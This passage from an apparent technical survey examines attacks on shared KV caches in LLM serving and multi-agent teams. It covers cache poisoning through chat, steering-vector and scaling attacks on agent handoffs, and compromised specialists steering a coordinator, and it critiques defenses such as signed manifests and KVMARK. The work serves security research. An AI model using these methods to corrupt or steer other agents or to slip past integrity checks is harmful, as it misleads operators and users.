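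The R²ECAP attack uses only the chat interface, without access to weights or gradients. The attacker gets the system to write misleading reasoning followed by a normal-looking response that contains a wrong answer, then saves that response to the shared store, as any satisfied user could.

Zhu and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on two sets of programming tasks. When a victim asked the exact question the attacker had prepared for, the attack succeeded in 40% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. It outperformed a limited-search HijackKV attack in eight of nine comparisons. When the system found stored answers by their similarity to a new question, the success rate fell to between 16% and 46%.

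The science results in the second test are weak evidence. GPQA questions have four options, and the attacker's option appeared 20% to 24% of the time, which is no more than random guessing would give. The programming results are more convincing because the attacker's specific change appeared 16% to 46% of the time, and a model is unlikely to make that change by chance. But the store seems to have contained only poisoned entries, while in a real system poisoned entries would compete with clean ones.

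The retained response also contains the wrong answer in readable form, so the later model could copy it. The researchers encoded the same response with and without the discarded reasoning to isolate the reasoning's effect. Success was higher with the reasoning for every model and dataset.

In another test, the retained text named neither of two possible answers, and only the discarded reasoning pointed to one of them. The model's preference shifted in the direction that reasoning indicated in 83 of 96 pairs. This is good evidence that the stored numbers carry specific information absent from the retained text, although the test measured probabilities, not the model's final answers.

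The researchers built the caches for these tests directly from prepared texts. In separate trials, they checked whether an attacker could get the system to write suitable texts itself. A search with up to 20 requests succeeded in 91% of trials with two rounds of conversation, but in 27% with three rounds.

A detector for prompt injections flagged just 1% of the retained responses. This is weak evidence that the attack is hard to detect, because many of those responses contained altered code and no injected instructions. Testing the code might reveal more. Zhu and colleagues recommend that operators inspect the prompt, the reasoning and the response before storing any part of the cache, but they did not test this defense.

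### What serving software accepts from outside

Users can also send hidden states directly if the operator turns on prompt embeddings in vLLM or in NVIDIA's serving software. NVIDIA describes checking the data's encoding and size. vLLM limits each payload to 2 GiB by default, so that a small file cannot expand until it fills the server's memory. That limit would still allow about 419,000 embeddings in Qwen3-4B. Neither check tests how the vectors affect the model.

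Most official security notices about these interfaces also concern ordinary software flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that malformed prompt embeddings could corrupt memory in vLLM, crash the software and possibly let an attacker run their own code. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), from a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.10.2 until it was fixed in 0.11.1.

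Cache transfers have had similar problems. GitLab's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) reports that the cache-transfer flaw in vLLM that Red Hat recorded also let attackers take control of a server by sending it malicious data. NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail* describes how LMDeploy, another serving engine, unpacked messages from other machines before checking what they were. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists several serious flaws in LMCache from October 2026. Some let attackers run code without logging in if they could reach the right network port, and another let them delete cached data.

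Software updates can fix these flaws, but they do not stop attacks like HijackKV, in which the attacker sends only valid text to software that works as designed. An attacker who uses one of these flaws to run code on the server may also gain write access to its caches.

One notice, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3480* (2026), does concern the cached numbers themselves. It describes a flaw in LMCache that "can poison KV cache entries". The software reduced each image's identifier to 16 bits, which allows only 65,536 values. If the values are evenly spread, about 300 images are more likely than not to include two with the same identifier. The system could then load one image's cache entries for a request about another. OSV rates the flaw as low severity because an attacker needs local access and the attack is complex. But the flaw shows that even exact-prefix reuse is safe only if different inputs reliably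 get different identifiers.

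## May and June 2026: The first attacks on teams of models that share caches

When agents pass their caches from one to the next, one altered handoff can affect every agent after it. Wang and colleagues tested this on LatentMAS in May 2026. In June, Brito and Baquero tested a team in which several specialists report to one coordinator. Both studies gave the attacker write access. In each experiment, all the agents were copies of one model, usually Qwen3-4B.

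### Turning a text attack into a direction

Wang and colleagues began with an attack in ordinary text. They rewrote one agent's instructions so that it would defend a wrong answer as its own opinion or, in programming tasks, write code with subtle bugs. For math questions, the wrong answer was always 0. They ran each question with and without these instructions and kept the pairs in which only the attacked run was wrong. Subtracting the clean run's hidden states from the attacked run's at the same place gives the change the hostile instructions caused.

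The researchers used three methods to summarize these changes as a direction. Two of them, the mean difference and the principal component, work as they do for ordinary steering vectors and need only the recorded runs. The third, RePS, trains a vector v so that adding it makes the attacked run's wrong answer more likely than the correct one:

$$\log p(y_{\text{wrong}}\mid x;\,+\alpha v)>\log p(y_{\text{right}}\mid x;\,+\alpha v)$$

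Here x is the hidden states of the clean run and α is the strength of the change. Training v requires gradients, so the attacker also needs the model's weights.

Finally, Wang and colleagues added the direction at a single layer in runs that contained no hostile text. They changed either an agent's own activations or the cache it passed to the next agent. They did not change the last agent, which writes the answer.

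### Agent states compared with handoffs

The table shows the percentage of correct answers under the strongest attack at each place. Without an attack, the team scored 87.0% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 91.0% on OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science) and 60.4% on HumanEval+ (programming).

| Task and method | Planner's state | Critic's state | Refiner's state | Planner → critic | Critic → refiner | Refiner → solver |
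|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, mean difference | 90.3 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 61.1 | 88.5 | 37.2 |
| GSM8K, principal component | 69.3 | 86.7 | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.7 | 49.6 |
| GSM8K, RePS | 29.2 | 25.7 | 19.5 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 19.5 |
| OpenBookQA, mean difference | 55.4 | 88.6 | 88.8 | 33.6 | 65.8 | 87.4 |
| OpenBookQA, principal component | 88.4 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 72.2 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| OpenBookQA, RePS | 41.8 | 55.6 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
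| HumanEval+, mean difference | 56.1 | 59.8 | 53.0 | 41.5 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| HumanEval+, principal component | 64.0 | 61.0 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 42.1 | 40.2 |
| HumanEval+, RePS | 4.3 | 42.7 | 3.1 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 46.3 |

Attacks on handoffs lowered average accuracy more than attacks on agents' states in eight of the nine rows, all except RePS on HumanEval+. Seven of the 54 attacks left accuracy above the clean score, and six of those targeted an agent's state.

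Wang and colleagues suggest that handoffs are more vulnerable because the next agent uses the cache directly in its computation without interpreting it as a message. In teams that exchanged text, by contrast, they found that rewriting an agent's instructions did more harm than tampering with its messages, because later agents could still correct a bad message. Because α multiplies vectors of different lengths at the two kinds of place, they compare the best attack they found at each, but these attacks may differ in size.

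### Strongest and typical results

For each attack in the table, the researchers found the layer where a change of strength 4 did the most damage, then tried strengths from 1 to 8 at that layer and reported the lowest accuracy. An attacker who can test settings in advance might achieve these results, but most settings did much less damage. The next table gives GSM8K results for the principal component. For its last column, the researchers tested random directions of the same length in a separate set of nine settings per row.

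| What the attack changed | Strongest setting | Mean | Median | Mean with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's state | 69.3% | 86.0% | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Keys in a handoff | 61.1% | 79.3% | 79.6% | 92.2% |
| Values in a handoff | 86.3% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 92.9% |
| Keys and values in a handoff | 43.4% | 74.0% | 81.0% | 87.3% |

Oddly, random damage mostly left accuracy above the clean score of 87.0%, probably because the clean score comes from different questions. The study used 300 GSM8K questions to build the directions and held back another 113. The clean score fits 300 questions (261 correct), but the handoff scores fit only 113. For example, 43.4% is 49 of 113 and does not match any whole number out of 300. If the 113 questions were easier, the right baseline for the handoffs may be about 93%. The attacks would then have lowered accuracy by about six points more than the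 paper reports, and the apparent gain at one handoff, from 87.0% to 88.5%, would be a loss.

This also affects the test on new questions. The paper reports that attacks on handoffs kept 92% of their effect on the 113 held-out questions. If the main handoff scores already come from those questions, that percentage is hard to interpret, but the main scores are then evidence that the directions work on questions the attacker has not seen.

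The largest drops are also hard to interpret, because some of the answers may have been broken rather than wrong. Wang and colleagues tried to exclude attacks that only broke the output by discarding settings in which more than 2% of answers were missing or garbled, but for HumanEval+ they allowed up to 55% of the programs to be missing. Their test for garbled text detected only empty answers, long runs of underscores and one particular corrupted phrase. Under RePS, the team got between 0% and 7.4% of OpenBookQA questions right after an attack on a handoff, although guessing among the four options would give about 25%. The published scores are not enough to tell whether the vector pushed the team away from the correct option, as it was trained to do, or whether many answers named no option and still passed the checks.

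### Whether the direction matters

The extracted direction lowered accuracy more than random directions of the same length in 34 of 36 settings. Accuracy averaged 77.9% with the extracted direction and 90.6% with random ones. In one setting, though, accuracy averaged 60.5% across three random directions, with a standard deviation of 46 points, so at least one of them did more damage than the extracted direction, which left accuracy at 59.3%.

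Wang and colleagues also built directions from ordinary differences between clean runs, and from runs that had failed without any attack. When they added these directions to handoffs, accuracy stayed between 86% and 94%. This is good evidence that the extracted directions carry something specific to the attack. But all of these controls used the principal component, and none tested RePS, which produced the largest drops in accuracy.

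There is less evidence that the directions reproduce the text attack's particular mistakes. On the questions used to build the directions, the planner-to-critic attack broke 92 answers, and 76 of those questions had also failed under the text attack. But the text attack broke so many answers that an overlap of about 61 would be expected by chance. The actual overlap is about a quarter larger than that, which is too little to support the paper's claim that the two sets of failures "closely match".

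One question was how many grams of chips a person can eat within a calorie limit. The correct answer is 48. Under the text attack, the team answered 0, on the grounds that only whole servings counted. It gave the same answer and reason when the researchers changed the planner's state instead, without any hostile text. The researchers selected their examples, so these show that a direction can produce a specific error but not how often it does.

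The attacks worked to some extent on other tasks and models. A direction built from GSM8K and added to the planner's handoff lowered HumanEval+ accuracy from 60.4% to 12.8%. Directions built from HumanEval+ had little effect on the other two tasks. Attacks on the three handoffs lowered GSM8K accuracy from 88.3% to between 61.1% and 81.4% on Qwen3-8B, and from 80.5% to between 54.9% and 75.2% on Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell almost to zero, but it was only 19.3% before the attacks.

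The attacks do not depend on the order of the agents either. When the planner, critic and refiner all reported directly to the solver, attacks on the critic's and refiner's handoffs cut accuracy from 81.3% to about 40%, while the attack on the planner's handoff lowered it by less than two points. In a team that passed averaged embeddings instead of caches, an attack on one handoff lowered accuracy by 29 points, and attacks on the other two lowered it by 3 and 7.

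### Keys against values

With the principal component, average accuracy on GSM8K was 65.5% after changing only the keys of a handoff, 87.9% after changing only the values, and 47.2% after changing both. Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to the different roles of keys and values in attention.

Two problems weaken the finding about values. First, two of the paper's tables disagree about accuracy after a change to the values in the critic-to-refiner handoff at layer 13 and strength 6. One gives 88.5%, while the other implies 29.2%. Second, at strength 4, changing the values in the planner's handoff had almost no effect in layers 8 to 18, counting from 0, but lowered accuracy by 53 to 74 points in every other layer. The researchers excluded layers where the output broke down, so their conclusion applies only to the middle of the model.

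In *KVMARK*, Beheshti and Xu (2026) repeated the mean-difference attack on 500 GSM8K questions while testing a way to mark caches. Their four-agent team, also built on Qwen3-4B, scored 92.4% without an attack.

| Change to the cache | Strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, keys and values | 0.5 | 91.8% |
| Mean difference, keys and values | 1 | 86.8% |
| Mean difference, keys and values | 2 | 1.4% |
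| Mean difference, values only | 4 | 74.2% |
| Mean difference, values only | 8 | 43.2% |
| Random noise, keys only | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Random noise, values only | 0.5 | 0.0% |

These results confirm that changing keys and values together is far more effective than changing values alone, but a strong enough change to the values alone also does serious damage. Accuracy is almost intact at strength 1 and almost gone at strength 2. In the last two rows, Beheshti and Xu scaled the noise to the normal size of the numbers in each layer, so even a strength of 0.5 is a large change. An attacker who only wants wrong answers therefore doesn't need to extract a direction. However, a direction can do harm with a smaller change, which may leave the output readable. Beheshti and Xu measured only accuracy, so their figures don't show whether the wrong answers were readable or garbled.

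### Specialists who each hold part of the evidence

In Brito and Baquero's team of models, several specialists each hold some of the facts needed to answer a question. Each sends the coordinator a short written statement and its full cache. The main test was HiddenBench, a set of 65 questions that no specialist can answer from its own evidence.

Without an attack, the coordinator answered 22 of the 65 questions correctly from the caches and 15 when it received only the statements, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The evidence that caches help is stronger for Qwen3-8B, which answered 27 correctly with caches and 17 with text (p = 0.03). It is also stronger on 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, where caches raised accuracy from 24.4% to 45.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 37.8% to 52.8% for Qwen3-8B. The statements were short, so longer messages might have closed part of the gap.

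To test whether the coordinator used the individual caches, Brito and Baquero reran the team with different subsets of specialists. The full team answered 21 questions correctly using caches, and 10 of those answers became wrong when one particular specialist was missing. The coordinator therefore relied on information from a single specialist for those answers, which gives a dishonest specialist an opportunity to influence them. The text team lost a similar proportion of its correct answers in the same way (7 of 16), so this dependence is not specific to shared caches.

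### False evidence and damaged caches

Brito and Baquero compromised one specialist per question. In the first attack, they instructed it to support a chosen wrong answer and let it compute its cache normally. This requires control of the specialist's instructions but no write access to its cache. In the other attacks, they left the cache entries for the specialist's prompt intact and changed only those for its five latent steps, which they replaced with random numbers, multiplied by 8 or reversed in sign. Text has no exact equivalent of these changes, so the last column shows rough counterparts.

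| Attack on one specialist | Correct with caches, of 65 | Earlier correct answers lost, of 21 | Correct in the text team, of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | – | 15 |
| False evidence | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| Random replacement | 0 | 21 | 19 |
| Multiplied by 8 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Signs reversed | 23 | 2 | 18 |

With two of the changes, the coordinator got no questions right, although they affected only five of the nearly 2,000 positions it received. The size of the keys seems to be the main reason. When Brito and Baquero used random entries with keys of normal size, the coordinator got 23 questions right, slightly more than without an attack. With entries taken from a different question, it got 22 right.

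The attention formula explains why size has a strong effect. In the earlier one-number example, the first token had key 2 and value 10, and the layer's output was 5.8. Multiplying both numbers by 8 raises the token's score from 2 to 16, so the token gets almost all the attention and the output becomes about 80. Enlarging a key that points away from the query would instead reduce the token's weight, but among many heads and layers some enlarged keys will point toward the query.

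Larger models were not reliably safer. With Qwen3-8B, random replacement cut correct answers from 27 to 13, and multiplying entries by 8 cut them to 0. On HotPotQA, random replacement cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 44.8% to 0% and Qwen3-8B's from 52.3% to about 36%. Simple filters can catch oversized entries, but an attacker with gradient access can find harmful entries of normal size.

### From spoiled answers to chosen ones

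Most of these results show only that an attacker can spoil answers. The coordinator's score of 0 out of 65 on HiddenBench suggests that it had stopped giving usable answers, since it would have got some questions right by luck if it had still been choosing among the possible answers. Wang and colleagues' attacks that produced readable wrong answers required more precision, but the attacker still did not have to choose which wrong answer the team gave.

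The best evidence of steering comes from the false-evidence attack, in which the coordinator gave the attacker's chosen answer to 27 of the 65 questions. This number needs a baseline, because the coordinator was wrong on 44 questions even without an attack and may have given some of the attacker's chosen answers anyway. The drop from 21 correct answers to 15 could also be chance (p = 0.15). In the text team, the same attack coincided with a rise from 15 to 21, which shows how much scores on 65 questions can vary.

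Brito and Baquero made a better comparison on a smaller set of 16 questions. They ran the team with every combination of specialists and calculated how much the dishonest one contributed, on average, to the rate of the attacker's chosen wrong answer. The full team gave that answer to 5 of the 16 questions, a rate of 0.31, and the dishonest specialist's average contribution was 0.30, which supports the view that its cache caused the steering. With a second dishonest specialist, the coordinator still gave the chosen answer 5 times.

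The specialist in this attack wrote its cache by reading and thinking about false claims. Neither study measured whether an attacker can make a team give a chosen answer by writing the cache's numbers directly. RePS might achieve this, since it trains a vector towards particular wrong answers, but Wang and colleagues counted only whether the final answer was correct. Neither study tried to make a team output a specific text, token for token. The agents answered questions and wrote code, and they had no tools for deleting files or sending messages. Wang and colleagues state that jailbreaks and misuse of tools would need separate tests.

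### The objection that write access is already enough

Security engineers usually dismiss an attack if it requires powers that already allow the same harm. Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2026) discusses a report that an attacker could disable security features by editing administrator-only settings. It compares the report to calling a lock insecure because somebody inside the house can open the door.

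Much of this objection applies here. Someone who controls the server that runs a team of agents can change their instructions or replace the final answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, rewriting one agent's instructions lowered GSM8K accuracy to between 21% and 35%. In their main results, no gradient-free cache attack lowered accuracy below 37%, although some stronger settings left out of those results did, in one case to zero. A weakness that exposes the cache may also expose everything else. An attacker who took over a server through vLLM's cache-transfer flaw, which OSV's *PYSEC 2026 567* also records, would have little reason to edit keys and values. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticized earlier attacks that overwrite caches for needing system-level access.

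The objection is weaker when an attacker can write to the cache but lacks these other powers. Ganesh and colleagues describe systems in which a protected part of the machine exchanges cache data with an unprotected accelerator. An attacker on that connection could alter the cache but not the prompt or the weights. Hardware faults are another example, though they give far less control. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) reports that CacheTrap's developers confirmed their attack by flipping a single bit on a physical graphics card.

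The most important exception is an agent that belongs to somebody else. Baser and colleagues cite a forecast by the research company Gartner that over 60% of multi-agent systems will include agents from more than one company by 2028. The owner of an outside agent can put any numbers into the cache it sends, but cannot directly change the coordinator's instructions, weights or output. An attack through the cache should therefore be compared with what the same agent could do by sending text.

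Brito and Baquero's results suggest that the cache gives this agent much more power to disrupt than text does. One specialist could use its cache to reduce the coordinator's correct answers to zero, while the text attacks left between 18 and 21 correct. An operator would soon notice a coordinator that never gives a usable answer. Quietly steering it to a chosen answer would be more dangerous, but the evidence that caches are better than text for this is still weak. Signing caches would not stop such an agent, because it could sign a harmful cache as its own.

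## June to November 2026: Proving who made a cache and that nobody changed it

A signature can still reveal whether somebody else changed an honest agent's cache before the receiver used it. In June 2026, Brito and Baquero tested a signed record that travels with each cache and detects any change made after signing. In November, Beheshti and Xu published KVMARK, which hides a mark in the cache's numbers. KVMARK reliably shows whose mark a cache carries, but its published rule would have accepted every altered cache in its tests.

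### Message authentication codes

A hash of the data, also called a digest, changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. A digest alone protects only against accidents, because an attacker who changes the data can simply compute a new one. A message authentication code prevents this by using a secret key as well. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft US standard, define the version that Brito and Baquero use:

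$$T=H\big((K_0\oplus\text{opad})\,\|\,H((K_0\oplus\text{ipad})\,\|\,M)\big)$$

H is the hash function, M is the message, and K₀ is the secret key, adjusted to a fixed length. ⊕ (XOR) combines the key bit by bit with one of two public constants, opad and ipad, and ∥ joins two strings. The sender attaches the result T, called a tag, to the message. The receiver recomputes the tag from the message it received, and a match shows that somebody who knows the secret key made the tag for exactly this message.

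The receiver also knows the secret key, so it could have made the tag itself. In a team with agents from several companies, an operator couldn't use the tag to prove to an outsider that another company's agent had sent a harmful cache. A digital signature would provide that proof, because only the sender holds the key that makes it.

### Brito and Baquero's signed manifest

Brito and Baquero authenticate a manifest, a short record describing the cache. It names the specialist, the session and the model, and includes a hash of the specialist's visible statement, a description of the cache's arrays and a digest of all their numbers. One tag covers the whole manifest, so an attacker cannot attach one specialist's genuine cache to another's statement or reuse a cache from an earlier session.

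On actual arrays, the code accepted the original and rejected copies with one number changed, all numbers multiplied by 8, or signs reversed. It also rejected the wrong session and the wrong secret key. Brito and Baquero then replayed records from their earlier experiments, and the check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. This second result is weaker evidence because the earlier experiments had saved descriptions of the caches but not all their numbers, so the replay mainly tested whether the software handled the records correctly. The evidence that the check detects changed numbers comes from the smaller test and from the known security of HMAC.

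After rejecting a cache, the coordinator can ignore that specialist or read its visible statement instead. Brito and Baquero tested both options by treating one specialist per question as having failed the check.

| What the coordinator used | HiddenBench, correct of 65 | HotPotQA, correct of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All caches, no attack | 21 | 47 |
| All caches, one damaged | 0 | 16 |
| The other specialists' caches only | 22 | 45 |
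| The other caches and the visible statement | 12 | 46 |

The specialist's cache was damaged by random replacement on HiddenBench and by a gradient-based attack on HotPotQA. Dropping the specialist restored accuracy on both. This result doesn't depend on the attack, because the coordinator never uses the damaged cache. Falling back to text worked equally well on HotPotQA but much worse on HiddenBench, so neither option is always better.

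These figures measure how well the team recovers after a rejection. They don't show that the manifest would have caught these attacks, because the specialist itself produced the bad cache and could have signed it. Even with the check, an outside attacker can still alter a cache to make the coordinator discard that specialist's evidence, and some correct answers depend on a single specialist.

### Identifying the model precisely

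A manifest protects only the facts it includes, and a model's name may not identify the model that computed the cache. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied servers that share one store of caches and run the same base model with different adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for particular tasks. The store filed caches by their tokens and the base model's name, so a server could load a cache made with another adapter. In one test, this lowered accuracy on short reviews from 94% to 64%, even without an attacker.

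Song and colleagues fixed this by including the adapter, the version and precision of the weights, the cache's number format and the customer's sharing permissions in each cache's identifier. This added at most 0.34 ms of delay, less than the normal variation between runs. They also found that an adapter's file name is not a safe identifier, because somebody can replace the file's contents and keep the name. Similarly, a signed manifest that gives only the model's name doesn't distinguish a safety-trained model from a de-aligned copy with the same name.

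Authenticated encryption adds secrecy to this kind of check. In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) broke an earlier scheme that only rotated and shuffled the cached numbers, then built VEILKV, which applies authenticated encryption to the cache in vLLM.

### How KVMARK marks a cache

KVMARK needs no separate record. The operator holds a master secret and derives a secret key for each agent from it. (These secret keys have nothing to do with the keys in attention.) In each layer, the agent's secret key selects 16 of the 128 numbers in every value vector and, separately, 16 in every key vector. It also determines a pattern of plus and minus signs, different for every layer and attention head. The sender then changes each selected number x at head h, position s and place j to

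$$\tilde x_{h,s,j}=x_{h,s,j}+\alpha\,\sigma_{h,s,j}$$

where σ is +1 or −1 and α is the strength of the mark.

Suppose four selected numbers are 5, 2, 5 and 2, the secret signs are +, −, − and +, and the strength of the mark, α, is 1. The marked numbers are 6, 1, 4 and 3. Their average is still 3.5, so nobody can detect the mark from the average. The verifier multiplies the marked numbers by the secret signs to get 6, −1, −4 and 3, which average 1, the value of α. With the wrong signs +, +, − and −, the average is 0.

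For real caches, the verifier multiplies by the signs and averages across heads. If y stands for the resulting numbers, the score for the keys or values of one layer is

$$c=\frac{\text{mean}(y)}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(y^2)}}$$

In the example, this is 1/3.94, or about 0.25. The overall score S averages c over all layers and over keys and values, and KVMARK accepts a cache if S is above 0.01.

The strength varies because Qwen3-4B's values have a standard deviation of about 0.03 in the first layer and almost 5 near the last. A mark of constant strength would be easy to notice in the early layers and hard to detect in the late ones. Beheshti and Xu therefore set α for values at 0.003 in the first five layers, 0.03 in the next nineteen and 0.15 in the last twelve. Keys in every layer are large compared with a mark of 0.03, so their α is 0.3 throughout.

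An attacker who could find the marked numbers could remove the mark. Nine statistical methods found at most 3 of the 16 on average, compared with 2 by chance. A small neural network used to tell marked caches from unmarked ones was right at most 23% of the time, so reversing its guesses would make it right at least 77% of the time. Accuracy this far below 50% suggests a problem with the test, perhaps because the data contained marked and unmarked copies of the same caches.

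### What KVMARK's detection rate measures

Beheshti and Xu checked 1,500 handoffs in a LatentMAS team. The lowest score with the right secret key was 0.291 and the highest with a wrong one was 0.007, so KVMARK accepted every genuine cache and no cache checked with a wrong secret key. With shorter caches, 2 of 500 wrong secret keys passed. The mark had little effect on the team's accuracy, which rose slightly on three benchmarks and fell from 71% to 69% on 300 medical questions, all within sampling error.

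The paper also reports 100% detection under every attack, but "detection" here means that the verifier still found the mark. Under KVMARK's own rule, the attacked caches would therefore pass.

| Change to the marked cache | Score | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Compression to 8-bit numbers | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| Mean difference, keys and values, strength 2 | 0.302 | 1.4% |
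| Mean difference, values only, strength 8 | 0.280 | 43.2% |
| Random noise, values only, strength 0.5 | 0.291 | 0.0% |
| Random noise, keys and values, strength 4 | 0.036 | 1.0% |

Every altered cache scored above 0.01, so KVMARK would have accepted all of them. A higher threshold would reject the heaviest noise but not the most precise attack. At strength 2, the mean-difference attack almost eliminated correct answers, but its average score was higher than harmless 8-bit compression's. No threshold can therefore reject the attack and accept the compression. These results contradict the paper's claim that any change strong enough to affect the receiver's reasoning also disrupts the mark.

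KVMARK's score averages over all positions and uses only an eighth of the numbers, so changing a few positions barely affects it. It also divides by the size of the numbers, so multiplying an entire cache by 8 leaves the score the same. In Brito and Baquero's experiments, multiplying five positions by 8 left the coordinator with no correct answers. If all positions have numbers of similar size, that change would lower the score by only about 5%.

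KVMARK can still catch an attacker who replaces the whole cache with one that lacks the right mark. It can also catch most replays, in which an attacker answers a new question with a genuine old cache, if each agent's secret key also depends on a hash of the question. Only one of 500 replayed caches passed with such a key, while all 500 passed when each agent's key was fixed. An old cache would still pass if a user asked the same question again, because the key would be the same.

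### Finding the altered layers

To test whether KVMARK can locate tampering, Beheshti and Xu added noise to the values in layers 19 to 35 and compared each layer's score before and after. Across 500 pairs of caches, the average score fell in all 17 attacked layers and stayed exactly the same in the other 19.

A receiver doesn't have the unaltered cache for comparison, and the drops were small. At layer 19, the score fell by an average of 0.015, from 0.136, and the reported test statistic implies that the drop varied by about 0.016 from cache to cache. The experiment therefore shows which layers an attack affects on average, but it doesn't show that a receiver could find the altered layers in a single cache. Beheshti and Xu suggest comparing each layer with its usual score, but they didn't test this.

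A manifest with a single digest can't locate changes either, but separate digests for each part of the cache could. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, use this approach to detect hardware faults in vLLM, with one checksum per block, typically 16 tokens. The server verifies the checksum whenever it reuses a block and recomputes the block if the check fails. They report negligible overhead. An attacker who can also rewrite the checksums would defeat this scheme, so protection against deliberate changes needs a secret key.

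### Choosing between a digest and a mark

| | Signed manifest | KVMARK |
|---|---|---|
| One changed number | Rejects | Almost no effect on the score |
| 8-bit compression after signing or marking | Rejects | Accepts |
| Tokens removed to save space | Rejects | Likely false alarm |
| Cache from another session or question | Rejects | Accepted 1 of 500 |
| Change to the honest cache | None | Small |
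| Reported time for a 14-token cache | Not reported | 224 ms to mark, 154 ms to check |

KVMARK's main advantage is that its mark survives 8-bit compression in transit. An operator who uses a manifest can get the same result by compressing the cache before signing it. Alternatively, each machine that changes the cache can check the old tag and issue a new one, but then the receiver has to trust that machine. A mapper raises the same problem because it changes every number. KVMARK currently requires all agents to have the same architecture, whereas a receiver can check a manifest and then run the mapper itself.

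The time KVMARK takes grows in proportion to the length of the cache, so 2,000 tokens would take nearly a minute to mark and check. Beheshti and Xu attribute most of the delay to generating signs in Python and expect a GPU version to be much faster. Even so, a manifest is better for detecting changes in transit, because it rejects small harmful changes that KVMARK accepts.

### Compromised senders

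Beheshti and Xu present KVMARK as a fix for the main weakness of signed manifests, which is that a compromised agent can sign a bad cache. They argue that such an agent can't produce a valid mark without the secret key. But in their design, each agent receives its own secret key at the start and marks its own caches, so a compromised agent already has the key it needs to mark a bad one. When discussing limitations, they concede that KVMARK can't detect an agent that reads its inputs, marks its cache correctly and deliberately produces harmful content.

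KVMARK adds a check across several handoffs. In LatentMAS, each agent adds entries to the cache it received, so the planner's mark should still be present when the cache reaches the last agent. The verifier found the mark in all 500 normal runs. When the critic ignored the planner's cache and made up its own, the verifier found the planner's mark in only 3 of 500 runs, even if the critic had added its own valid mark.

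This catches an agent that discards earlier work, but not one that keeps the earlier entries and adds harmful ones. An agent could probably also alter the earlier entries undetected, since the mark survived the mean-difference attack. Signing each agent's entries separately would expose both altered and missing entries, as long as every agent copies the earlier numbers exactly. Neither method helps in Brito and Baquero's team, where specialists report directly to the coordinator and a bad cache has no earlier entries to check.

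In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) studied the same weakness in text messages and wrote that a lying agent with its own signing key "signs its own lie". Ghosh's protocol gives the signing keys to a separate service, which records the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't edit. The receiver treats a claim such as "the tests passed" as proven only if somebody other than the agent supplied the evidence. In a test with 712 false messages, receivers accepted 10 without a warning, all of them based on outdated evidence. A KV cache contains no explicit claims that a receiver could check this way, but a similar log could record which model computed the cache and from what text.

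### Proving which model ran

That record needs evidence the sender can't forge, which special hardware can supply. A trusted execution environment isolates a program so that even the machine's owner can't secretly change it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains how such hardware proves what it ran, which is called remote attestation. The hardware measures the program when it starts. After the program turns an input x into an output r, the hardware signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of x and r. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with that of an approved program.

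If r were a KV cache and the measurement covered the model's weights, the receiver could confirm that an approved model had computed the cache from a particular text. This would expose an attacker who had replaced the sender with a de-aligned copy. The hash of x and r is essential because ordinary attestation shows which software is installed but not what it computes afterwards, as *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) explains.

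Current hardware can protect large models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects KV caches in GPU memory and on the links between processors. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that Google and Amazon offered suitable infrastructure, though not through their main model interfaces, and that Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such service. Attestation also requires trusting the chip maker's keys and firmware, as *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out.

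### Recomputing some of the caches

The receiver's operator can also run the sender's model on the same text and compare the results. The comparison has to tolerate small numerical differences between GPUs. *TOPLOC* (2025) makes this comparison using compact fingerprints of activations. In tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

Recomputing every cache would cancel the saving that motivated the handoff, but an operator could recompute a random sample. If the operator checks 5% of handoffs, an attacker who alters 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting caught, though some of the altered caches will probably have done harm by then.

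Checking a few entries in every cache is less promising. *VeriLLM* (2025) mentions a scheme that samples KV cache entries and recomputes parts of the run from saved checkpoints. Without checkpoints, recomputing a late entry in a deep layer requires processing nearly all the text before it. A sample can also miss an attack that changes only a few positions. If an attacker changes 5 of 2,000 positions, checking 20 at random finds at least one changed position only about 5% of the time.

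The verifier also needs the sender's weights and the original text, which another company may refuse to share. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computation was correct without revealing either. But the most efficient system known, according to FlashProve-Next, took about 71 to 93 times as long as prefill, which is far too slow for a handoff meant to save time.

### When a genuine cache is harmful

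These methods establish where a cache came from or whether it was computed correctly, but none establishes that it is safe to use. A specialist that reads false evidence can still compute its cache correctly and sign it. Baser and colleagues attacked receivers without writing to the cache. They also found that translating a cache for a different model can change which requests the receiver refuses, even when the sender is honest and nobody has tampered with anything.

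## October and November 2026: Safety training that is lost when another model does the reading

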